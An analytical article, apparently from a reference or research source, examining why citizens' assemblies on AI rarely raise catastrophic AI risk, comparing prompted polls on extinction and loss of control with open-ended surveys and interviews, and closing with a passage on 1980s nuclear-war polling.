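# Whether lay participants raise catastrophic AI risk when the agenda is left open

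## Open agendas in public deliberation on AI

Public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) means bringing members of the public together, giving them time to learn about the technology, and asking them what governments and other institutions should do about it. These lay participants attend as citizens, not as experts or representatives of an organisation. A Belgian ministry, a Swiss university and an American county have organised such meetings since 2024.

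When a pollster names a catastrophic AI risk (human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a mass scale), majorities commonly say that it concerns them, but the reports of citizens' assemblies on AI rarely mention such risks. In one Swiss project, 63% of 734 survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The forty residents who then met as an assembly wrote twenty proposals on matters such as training, copyright and cybercrime, but none that deals with AI escaping control (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

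A concern can drop out at many points between a questionnaire and a list of proposals. Where it drops out depends a good deal on the type of process and how much of the agenda the organisers leave to participants.

### Assemblies, dialogues and online consultations

The non-profit DemocracyNext, in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, defines a citizens' assembly as a group chosen by lottery, broadly representative of a community, whose members learn about an issue and look for common ground on recommendations. Organisers also call it a jury, panel or council, depending on the country and the size of the group. The format is well established. By October 2023, a database at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed 733 processes of this general kind. They vary a lot in depth. The OECD, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, counts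 any process lasting at least a full day, while Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, recommends at least four days in person.

Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, holds that the public authority responsible for an issue should commission any assembly on it. That is the usual arrangement. Belgium's foreign ministry organised a panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union, but a university initiated the Swiss assembly.

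Public dialogue is a looser format, associated mainly with British science policy. *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* (Sciencewise) describes how members of the public question scientists, interest groups and policy makers, and answer questions in turn. Sciencewise, the government programme that supports these dialogues, requires a "policy hook", a clear link to an upcoming decision. *Sciencewise* (Weeks, 2026) gives the example of a 2012 dialogue, commissioned by the fertility regulator, on an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people. More than 1,000 members of the public contributed.

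A dialogue does not have to end in a vote. Sciencewise asks organisers to report the reasons for disagreement as carefully as any collective statement, so a worry shared by only a few participants is more likely to be published than in an assembly that reports only what most members support.

Participants in an online consultation never have to meet. The organisers post short seed statements, and participants agree or disagree with each one and can add their own for others to vote on. Governments and AI companies have both commissioned such consultations.

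The assembly has the most elaborate procedure of the three. Organisers usually invite a random sample of residents, then select from the volunteers a group that matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits. Members read a briefing pack and hear speakers, and in a well-run assembly they can ask for more speakers if they notice gaps. They talk in small groups, and then facilitators or the members themselves cluster the many individual remarks under a few headings, from which the group picks its priorities. Small teams draft recommendations and the whole assembly votes on them.

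DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for inclusion in the final report at 75–80% support. It also advises members to show their drafts to the commissioner beforehand so that officials can ask for clarification, although the members keep the final say over the text. In a recent case in Snohomish County, Washington, forty residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations in the final vote, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

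### Degrees of openness

Nearly every process has a remit, the question or task the organisers set. *Framing the Remit* (Carson, 2018), which draws on the experience of Australian facilitators, concludes that a remit should be broad enough to generate ideas but not so broad that people wander off topic. It also recommends that the remit closely fit what the decision maker will eventually decide. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants recommendations to have an effect, but it means that a county council asking about its own use of AI leaves participants little room to raise human extinction.

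Within those limits, organisers vary in how much they let participants decide. An open phase is any part of a process in which participants choose the topics, questions or concerns themselves. The term covers at least three different arrangements.

The most open agenda lets participants choose any topic. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has had a permanent system of this kind since 2019. Carnegie UK explains in *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) that a council of 24 randomly selected former panel members decides what the next citizens' panel will discuss, and that any citizen may propose a topic. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, a review of the first five years, lists the topics chosen: care, inclusion in education, affordable housing, digitalisation, the integration of immigrants, and student skills. Neither catastrophic AI risk nor nuclear war is on the list.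 The panels advise a regional parliament, and people who know that will tend to pick problems it can do something about.

Organisers more often set the subject and let participants decide which concerns to raise. For the Belgian AI panel, sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends in early 2024 to propose the direction that the European Union should take on AI. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), published by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, presents nine key messages from the panel, under headings that range from work and education to deepfakes and global agreements.

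The narrowest arrangement lets participants add to a list that someone else has prepared. Brancaforte and Pfeffer (2022), in *Setting the Remit for a Climate Assembly*, describe how experts wrote most of the scenarios and policy options for the United Kingdom's climate assembly. Members chose among them and added recommendations on issues that cut across the options. Online consultations with seed statements work in much the same way, since people can write whatever they like but first read a list that shows them what sort of statement belongs there.

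The timing of expert input can also affect which issues members raise. Members of Denmark's climate assembly chose their issues before any expert input in one round, and after hearing from experts about the climate in the other. Brancaforte and Pfeffer report that organisers and members seem to have preferred hearing the experts first, because members then knew what was at stake in each option. That design is probably better for policy advice, but it is worse for finding out what lay participants would raise by themselves, because the resulting list reflects the speakers as well as the members.

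Not every deliberation on AI needs an open agenda. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most capable systems. Because this remit would already introduce the danger, any discussion of catastrophe would be evidence of how members judge the danger, not of whether they would have raised it unprompted.

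### From private belief to published output

Catastrophic AI risk appears in an assembly's published recommendations or report only if the concern gets through seven stages. A participant must hold the concern, recall it during the meeting, and decide to say it aloud. Somebody must then write it down, on a sticky note or in a facilitator's record. When the notes are clustered, it must go under a heading that still carries its meaning. If "it could turn on us" ends up under "safety and trust", the concern is effectively lost even though the note was kept. A recommendation based on the concern must then win a vote, and the report's editors must print it.

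Outsiders can usually see only the final report. Chwalisz's principles keep small-group discussions private to protect participants from lobbying and harassment, so readers of the report cannot check what people said in them.

Participants can raise a concern in most assemblies without it appearing in the recommendations. Suppose, hypothetically, that one lay participant in twenty would bring up human extinction without a cue. The chance that a random group of forty contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Under a 75% rule, though, a recommendation needs thirty votes out of forty. Even at the level of concern in the Swiss survey, 63%, only about 25 of the forty would share the worry, and if they alone voted for a proposal about it, the proposal would fail by five votes.

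Three explanations for the silence compete, and they act at different stages.

One possible reason participants don't raise catastrophic AI risk is that it matters less to them than other concerns, however likely they think it is. A participant may believe that AI could kill millions and still prefer to use her two minutes to talk about her son's school, because the school is closer to her life or because she thinks something can be done about it. Low priority affects what people say, which headings they pick and how they vote. If it is the main cause, participants should still rank catastrophe low when they see it on a full list of concerns.

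Another possible explanation is lack of prompting. Most poll results on extinction come from questions that name the danger, whereas participants in an open phase have to raise it themselves. On this account, people hold the concern, but it does not occur to them when everyone in the room is discussing deepfakes and jobs. One mention by a speaker or a neighbour should then be enough to bring the subject into the discussion, and people should treat it as important once it comes up.

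The remaining explanation is how organisers run the process. A remit can exclude the subject before anyone arrives, and Involve recommends telling participants at the start what is out of scope. After the discussion, note-taking, clustering, voting thresholds and editing can each remove a concern that participants voiced. If this explanation is right, notes, transcripts or a minority report (a statement by participants who disagree with the majority's recommendations or want to add to them) should contain the concern while the recommendations omit it.

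These are not exclusive, and they are sometimes hard to separate. An expert's talk is a prompt, but the organisers chose the expert. Clustering also mixes priority with procedure. When the Swiss assembly reduced eight clusters of issues to five, its members were expressing their priorities, but the method set the limit of five. Such a limit can leave an issue out entirely even if members thought it only slightly less important than the ones they kept.

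### What counts as raising catastrophe

Participants seldom use the vocabulary of AI researchers, so anyone reading their remarks has to decide which ones count as raising catastrophic risk. A four-step scale makes that decision explicit. The example remark at each step is invented.

1. **The speaker names extinction or mass death.** "One day these systems could wipe us out."
2. **The speaker names AI escaping human control.** "Once it stops taking orders, nobody will be able to switch it off."
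3. **The speaker says that AI is becoming too powerful.** "It's getting too powerful, and it's happening too fast."
4. **The speaker asks only for human oversight.** "A doctor should always check what the computer decides."

If each of these four remarks came from a different table at the same assembly, the number of tables reported as raising catastrophe would depend on what the reader counted as catastrophe. Counting only talk of death gives one table. Including escape from control gives two, and including "too powerful" gives three. A generous reader who takes the request for a doctor's signature to express a fear of runaway machines would count all four.

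The definition of catastrophic AI risk covers the remark about being wiped out. It also covers the remark about the off switch if the speaker means a permanent loss of control. "Too powerful" is ambiguous because it may refer to the power of companies. The Belgian panel, for example, worried that a few mostly non-European firms control the development of AI. The remark about the doctor is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a person who fears nothing worse than a wrong diagnosis would say the same.

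Real texts are harder to classify than invented ones. In their preamble, the Swiss participants included the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on the autonomous decisions of AI systems. They were asking for oversight, though "bad master" suggests a stronger concern. The Belgian report opens with a poem in which a participant puts AI alongside TNT and the splitting of the atom and warns that the genie has left the bottle. Coding by imagery would put the poem at the top of the scale, even though it contains no literal claim that AI will kill anyone or escape human control.

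Poll questions also need to be placed on the scale. The Swiss survey asked about AI becoming "too powerful or uncontrollable", which combines two steps, and some of the 63% may have had only the milder one in mind. A reader who then searches the assembly's proposals for the word "extinction" is comparing different steps, which explains part of the gap between poll and report.

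## Polls that name extinction or loss of control

Polls that name a catastrophic AI risk measure several different things, which news reports often treat as the same. The same person can think that AI might cause human extinction, put the chance at 5%, rarely worry about it, and consider nuclear war far more dangerous. One pollster would count this person among those who think extinction is possible, and another among those who rank other dangers higher.

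Most of the recent polls are American, and several date from September 2026, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and the story was reported worldwide, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. Polls from that month may have measured concern at a peak.

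### How likely people think extinction is

Pollsters have got very different answers when asking how likely AI is to end humanity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in April 2023 and compared its results with those of a recent poll by the company YouGov. YouGov asked again for Yahoo News in 2025. Jain (2026) reports a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico.

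| Date | Pollster and US sample | Outcome named | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov | AI causes human extinction, no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely | Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | AI causes human extinction within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, same sample | AI causes human extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
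| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | AI destroys humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely | SmarterArticles |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | Advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | The Express Tribune |

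In two of these polls, a majority saw a danger. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate answers, the total falls from a majority to 37%. People with no firm view often choose a middle option, so some of that 26% probably meant "don't know". Still, respondents who sincerely called the risk moderate do think extinction is plausible.

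The Yahoo News poll is the only one in which most people called the outcome likely. The Argument's poll found about half that share some eight months later. The difference is hard to attribute to falling concern, given how high the September figures are, and it is probably too large to come from polling registered voters rather than all adults. The wording is a more likely explanation, because "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct" and a respondent could take it to include the ruin of civilisation. There is therefore decent evidence that most Americans consider extinction plausible, but much weaker evidence that most consider it likely.

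Time limits also affect the answers. YouGov's 2023 question had none, and Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. When Rethink Priorities set a limit of ten years, most people chose "not at all likely" or "slightly likely". The answer scale probably contributed to the difference. Someone with a faint suspicion could choose "slightly likely" and not count towards Rethink Priorities' 9% or 22%, but the same person might have told YouGov "somewhat likely" and counted towards its 44%.

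In the Yahoo News poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, ten points more than expected it to destroy humanity. At least one respondent in ten therefore expected loss of control without expecting destruction. Searching an assembly's notes only for talk of death would miss participants who hold this view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though that could mean anything from one injury to a catastrophe.

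### Numerical estimates

Since "moderate" and "likely" mean different things to different people, some researchers ask for a number. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, according to a 2024 Rethink Priorities report.

Both figures can be right because one is the most common answer and the other is the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order of size. Suppose 20 out of 100 respondents say 1%, 29 give various figures between 2% and 12%, three say 15%, and the other 48 give figures from 20% to 100%. The most common answer is 1%, as long as fewer than 20 people give any other single figure. The median is 15%, because the fiftieth and fifty-first answers are both 15%.

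Opinions are so spread out that neither the 1% figure nor the 15% median describes a typical respondent well. Someone could still quote the first as evidence that the public dismisses the danger, or the second as evidence of alarm. The median also fits the verbal answers better than it first appears, because a person who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call extinction only "slightly likely".

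Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which pushes the median up. Estimates can also vary with how people enter them. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 570 people on arguments about AI risk, respondents' initial estimates varied with whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. It's probably best to treat the 15% as a sign that many people give the danger real weight, and not to read much into the exact value.

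### Concern and everyday worry

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. The total was 43% in June 2025. The later increase seems to be mostly among liberals. In September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

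Other September polls also show a political divide, though its size varies with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The gap was wider when YouGov asked about AI's risks in general on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called these risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. An assembly that requires 75% support for a recommendation would need votes from both sides.

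Rethink Priorities observes that when people tell a pollster they are "concerned" about extinction, they may be reporting how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Almost anyone could say they are concerned about extinction because it would be bad.

Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm from AI, so the share who worried daily about extinction was presumably smaller. But the question didn't compare AI with other dangers, and most people may not worry daily about nuclear war either.

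People also seem to worry more about AI now than they did in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. The two questions differ somewhat, so the comparison is inexact.

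Quinnipiac also has the highest figure for concern about survival, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The question is worded very cautiously. YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas a respondent can worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival and still expect humanity to cope. The combined 73% is good evidence of unease, but it doesn't measure how many people expect extinction or even think it fairly likely.

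Asking about a broader danger does not always raise the share of people who are concerned. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the 43% for AI nine months earlier, even though the broader question also covers nuclear weapons. Respondents probably don't think through every technology that could kill everyone before they answer, so they react more strongly when the question names one.

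Polls may also understate belief in extinction risk if people fear that admitting it makes them look foolish. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have attributed to others a view they were reluctant to admit. They may equally have overestimated how worried other people were, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which. If embarrassment affects answers to an online questionnaire, it should have a larger effect on what people say in a room full of strangers.

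### Statements, definitions and lists

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, so asking whether they agree that AI threatens humanity is likely to produce more expressions of concern than asking them to choose between that claim and its opposite. Questions that ask how likely something is or how concerned people are avoid most of this bias, but their wording can still favor one answer.

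Rethink Priorities tried to reduce that lean when it asked about a pause in some AI research. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed it, and added a short account of other technology leaders' views. Support was still 51%, compared with 58–61% across YouGov's versions, so the more neutral wording perhaps lowered it by seven to ten points. A similar drop would remove the majority in the Yahoo News result, although nobody has shown that the same correction applies there.

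Definitions can have much larger effects. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A Rethink Priorities poll about two months later put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines, but its own poll also offered different answer options and had a larger sample, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

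Polls usually find lower numbers when people tick items on a list than when they rate each item separately. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 American adults a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied. Only 47% ticked "concerned". Six months later, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, even though that is a more specific concern. The news in September and the question format each explain some of the difference. A list lets people choose a similar word, and 54% ticked "cautious", whereas a rating question asks everyone how concerned they are.

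### Ranking AI against other dangers

AI ranks near the bottom when people compare it with other possible causes of extinction. In 2023 YouGov asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (38%), pandemics (29%) and a meteor or asteroid (20%). AI got 17%, the same as the disappearance of bees. Rethink Priorities allowed its American respondents only one choice, and 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic.

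The limit on choices explains some of the gap between 17% and 4%. Someone who thinks AI is the second most likely cause of extinction can name it if allowed three choices, but not if allowed only one. Both questions also ask what is most likely to kill everyone, not what should take priority, so someone who answers "nuclear war" may still think AI is the danger governments most neglect.

The Argument's poll comes closer, since it asked voters for their two top issues. Only 6% named AI, though 27% thought it would probably cause extinction. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so about 2% expected extinction and named it. This means about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people barely more likely to name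 AI as a top issue.

This is striking evidence that people can believe in a risk without making it a priority. But it doesn't explain why an assembly on AI would discuss jobs and leave out extinction. The 6% covers AI as a whole, including everyone who named it because they fear for their job. And participants at a meeting about AI would be weighing catastrophe against the other harms AI might do, not against nuclear war.

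When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This suggests that loss of control comes second to human misuse. The result is better evidence about who people expect to cause the harm than about how large they expect it to be, because someone who chose misuse may have been thinking of a terrorist attack that kills millions, which is also a catastrophic AI risk.

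The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) offers the fullest comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself) 56%, and misinformation 52%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue" did.

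The results imply that between 25% and 50% of respondents were worried about AI going rogue. At least a quarter were worried about each harm, and a majority was "not worried" about every harm except the top three.

Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second of the five points, so these percentages measure how widespread each worry is, not which one matters most to people. A woman who is terrified of rogue AI and somewhat worried about her job adds one to each total. Anthropic let respondents pick only three hopes from a list of 17. The same limit on fears would have been a much better test of priority.

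The Anthropic results fit the low-priority explanation for the silence, though they count worried people and do not rank worries. Even at the lower bound of 25%, ten people in an assembly of forty would be at least somewhat worried about AI going rogue. Low priority could easily explain why those ten would lose a vote, but it is a less convincing explanation if none of them mentions the subject.

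## Surveys and interviews that name no danger

People mention catastrophic AI risk much less often when they have to come up with the concern themselves. In 2025 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center and Anthropic each asked large numbers of lay people open questions about what could go wrong with AI. About 5% to 10% gave an answer that might count as a catastrophe, depending mostly on how broadly one interprets the answers.

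No facilitator or vote filters what respondents write in a survey, so the way organisers run assemblies can't explain a low figure here. But researchers sort the answers into categories, and a concern can be lost in that sorting, as it can when an assembly groups its sticky notes.

### Pew's question about the main reason

Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults between 9 and 15 June 2025. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) explain that Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so the results should describe the country fairly well. Respondents first rated the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked half of the sample, including 1,515 people who had rated the risks high, to explain their rating in their own words.

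In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, respondents' most common reason for concern about AI, at 27%, was that it erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Damage to accurate information was named by 18%, difficulty controlling AI by 17%, and crime and other harmful uses by 11%.

Of the 57% of American adults who rated the risks high, 17% gave control as a main reason, which is about one adult in ten (9.7%). The share would probably be a bit larger if everyone had to answer, because Pew did not ask the 26% who called the risks medium, and 16% of those it did ask left the question blank.

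"Control" covers very different worries. The only answer Pew prints under that heading comes from a man in his sixties, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected upheaval, but he was complaining about slow legislation and mentioned neither extinction nor machines that escape their operators. In its full results, Pew Research Center (2025) divides the 17% into "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%), and his answer presumably belongs to the second. Pew had no category for extinction. Someone who wrote that AI would kill everyone was probably counted under "AI taking over", though a coder could also have chosen "Other" (6%).

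Counting only "AI taking over" gives 9% of 57%, or about 5% of all adults. This is probably the better estimate of unprompted concern about losing control. It happens to match the one in twenty assumed earlier for an assembly of forty. The estimate is still rough, because people also say AI is "taking over" when they mean customer service lines, and because with 1,515 respondents the sampling error on a figure of 9% is between one and two points either way.

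Earlier questions may have affected the ranking. Immediately before the ratings in its published questionnaire, Pew asked how concerned people were that "people's ability to do things on their own will get worse" because of AI. Respondents had just thought about that danger when Pew asked for their main reason, so it's not surprising that eroded abilities ranked first. Pew had also asked how much control people have over AI in their own lives, which may have added some answers to "No control over AI". In the published questions before the ratings, Pew didn't mention extinction or AI taking over.

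The subject also came up when Pew asked about AI's benefits. The other half of the sample explained how they had rated those benefits, and among the 421 people who rated them low, 4% (only about 17 people) gave AI taking over as the reason.

### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Classifiers built on Claude then labelled the transcripts, and could give one interview several labels for concerns.

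The interviewer first asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could be developed in any way "that would be contrary to your vision or what you value". The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk was the least common of the thirteen main categories, at 6.7%, or around 5,000 people.

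Existential risk ranks last of thirteen concerns, but Anthropic also reports several rarer ones: bias and discrimination came up in 5% of interviews, environmental costs in 4%, intellectual property and data rights in 4%, and harm to democracy in 3%. If Claude users are any guide, people think of existential risk at least as readily as copyright, and the Swiss assembly wrote a proposal on copyright. An assembly can therefore address a subject that people rarely mention unprompted, although a speaker may have raised copyright with the Swiss members.

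People voiced 2.3 concerns on average, so existential risk made up about 3% of all concerns raised (6.7 out of every 230). About 11% of people had no concerns.

Anthropic's figure of 6.7% covers fears that AI would become uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned (pursuing goals that conflict with humanity's), as well as fears of extinction. This is broader than the definition of catastrophic AI risk, since a person can worry about superintelligence without expecting mass death or a permanent loss of control. But the figure may also leave out people who feared an engineered pandemic, because the classifiers put bioweapons under "malicious use" (13.0%), together with scams and hacking.

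Asking about hopes first probably lowered the figure. The later question refers back to the person's own vision, so someone who has just wished for help with emails is likely to think next of AI getting the emails wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have kept participants focused on the positive, and that participants may have put less effort into the later answers.

The sample is also a poor guide to the general public. Participants had found Claude valuable enough to keep using it, and 67% viewed AI positively, which should make them less likely to raise catastrophe. But they may also have read more about AI than most people, and they were using a product from a company that warns of catastrophic risks. One American software engineer told the interviewer, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." Few people outside the field would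 put it that way. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Responses also varied by region. People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America tended to raise practical worries, such as unreliability and jobs, more than abstract ones, including existential risk. The share who raised existential risk in North America and Western Europe, which supplied nearly half of the interviews, is therefore presumably somewhat above the worldwide 6.7%.

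### AI researchers as a comparison

Perhaps most lay people don't mention catastrophe because they have never heard a serious argument for it. AI researchers are a useful comparison, since most of them must have come across the idea. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers. They asked in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They coded the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three codes.

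Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Being familiar with existential risk is evidently not enough to make people name it as their greatest worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and they present the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. The figure only partly supports this, because the study coded "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk could bring the total to as much as 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. The true total for catastrophe is probably lower, since some of the alignment answers were about everyday decisions. Still, with 51 codes in use, any broad concern can look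 small when it is split among several of them.

Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not.

One of the answers also shows why searching for keywords is a bad way to count mentions. A researcher brought up HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers in two famous films, but said that such machines were not the worry. O'Donovan and colleagues sensibly coded the answer as malicious use. Respondents who think of the danger and dismiss it, as this researcher did, are very different from those who never think of it, but both count as not raising it.

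### What an open question measures

The rates in the table come from different populations and different categories, so the gaps between them mean little. They are all low.

| Question | Who was asked | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for rating AI's risks high (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 1,515 US adults who rated the risks high | "AI taking over" | 9%, or about 5% of all adults |
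| Same question | Same people | Any concern about human control of AI | 17%, or about 10% of all adults |
| Ways AI could develop against one's vision or values (Anthropic, December 2025) | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned, or that causes extinction | 6.7% |
| The one thing that most worries you about AI (O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024) | 3,718 AI researchers | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |

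An open question captures what comes to mind in the few seconds before someone starts typing. Most people stop after one or two points, particularly if asked for a main reason, so their other beliefs go unrecorded.

An open question can miss most of the people who hold a worry. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people worry about AI escaping human control, and that each of them has seven other worries about AI that are just as likely to come to mind. If a pollster asks for one worry, about five of the 40 will name loss of control. If the pollster asks for two, about ten will. A rate of 5% could therefore mean that 40% of people hold the worry, or that only 5% do and they think of little else. So a low rate does not show that people disbelieve in the danger, and the polls that name extinction suggest that many of them don't.

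Personal experience influences which concerns come to mind. Of the Claude users who described AI's unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, 79% had seen it happen, whereas nobody has seen AI cause human extinction. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because jobs were the second most common concern in Anthropic's interviews, and most of the people who feared economic displacement had not yet seen it happen.

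People report nearly every concern more often when they are shown a list. The British government's department for science and technology (DSIT 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and showed them a list of possible risks from AI. Inaccurate information worried 74% and job losses 63%, and only 3% had no concerns. Some drop in concern about catastrophe is therefore expected on open questions, and the useful comparison is whether it drops further than other concerns do.

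Anthropic's two studies from late 2025 allow a rough comparison, since one gave Americans a list of harms and the other was the set of open interviews. Job worries were about three times as common with the list (64% compared with 22%), and misinformation worries were about four times as common (52% compared with 14%). Somewhere between 25% and 50% worried about AI going rogue when given the list, while 6.7% raised existential risk in the interviews, a ratio of between just under four and about seven and a half. On these figures, catastrophe depends on prompting at least about as much as misinformation does, and possibly about twice as much. The samples and definitions differ too much to say more, but the comparison gives no sign that people volunteer catastrophe unusually readily.

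British surveys offer some evidence on whether low priority is the reason. The government's regular survey of attitudes to data and AI includes an open question that asks people for one word to describe how they feel about AI. In DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), "scary" was the most common response, with 444 of 3,225 valid answers (14%). Another 103 people wrote "robot", down from 228 two years earlier, which DSIT says may mean the public has a more realistic picture of AI. Someone who writes "scary" could be thinking of extinction or of a scam phone call, so these answers don't show how often people raise catastrophe.

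The previous round of the same survey, in August 2023, also asked people to choose up to three of the greatest risks from a list. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2023), published by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), reports that 34% of 4,225 adults chose humans losing control over AI. Only job displacement (45%) and the loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) were chosen more often, and 14% chose bias. Because people could choose no more than three risks, their answers reflect priority. The result suggests that many British adults ranked loss of control among the most serious risks once they saw it listed, which fits the lack-of-prompting explanation better than the low-priority one. However, the result is more than three years old, and people who judge a risk to be among the greatest may not want to spend a meeting on it.

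## Why people may leave out a danger they think possible

Research on how Americans thought about nuclear war in the 1980s is the closest precedent for the silence about catastrophic AI risk.

In December 1983, 60% of respondents to a survey for *Time* magazine said the possibility of nuclear war worried them personally "a lot", and another 25% said "a little". But in a poll from the same month, only 18% named nuclear war as the country's top concern, while 52% named economic problems. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports both results. The 18% was twice the 1983 average of 9%, and came shortly after about 100 million people had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack.

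### Nuclear war as the most important problem

Pollsters usually measure the public's priorities by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) investigated why so few Americans answered "nuclear war". The danger might not occur to people answering in their own words, so the researchers compared the open question with a closed one. Asking about one country might also steer people away from a threat to everyone, so they compared asking about the nation with asking about the world. Neither change explained the low rate. Most people thought nuclear war would not happen, or not soon enough to be pressing.

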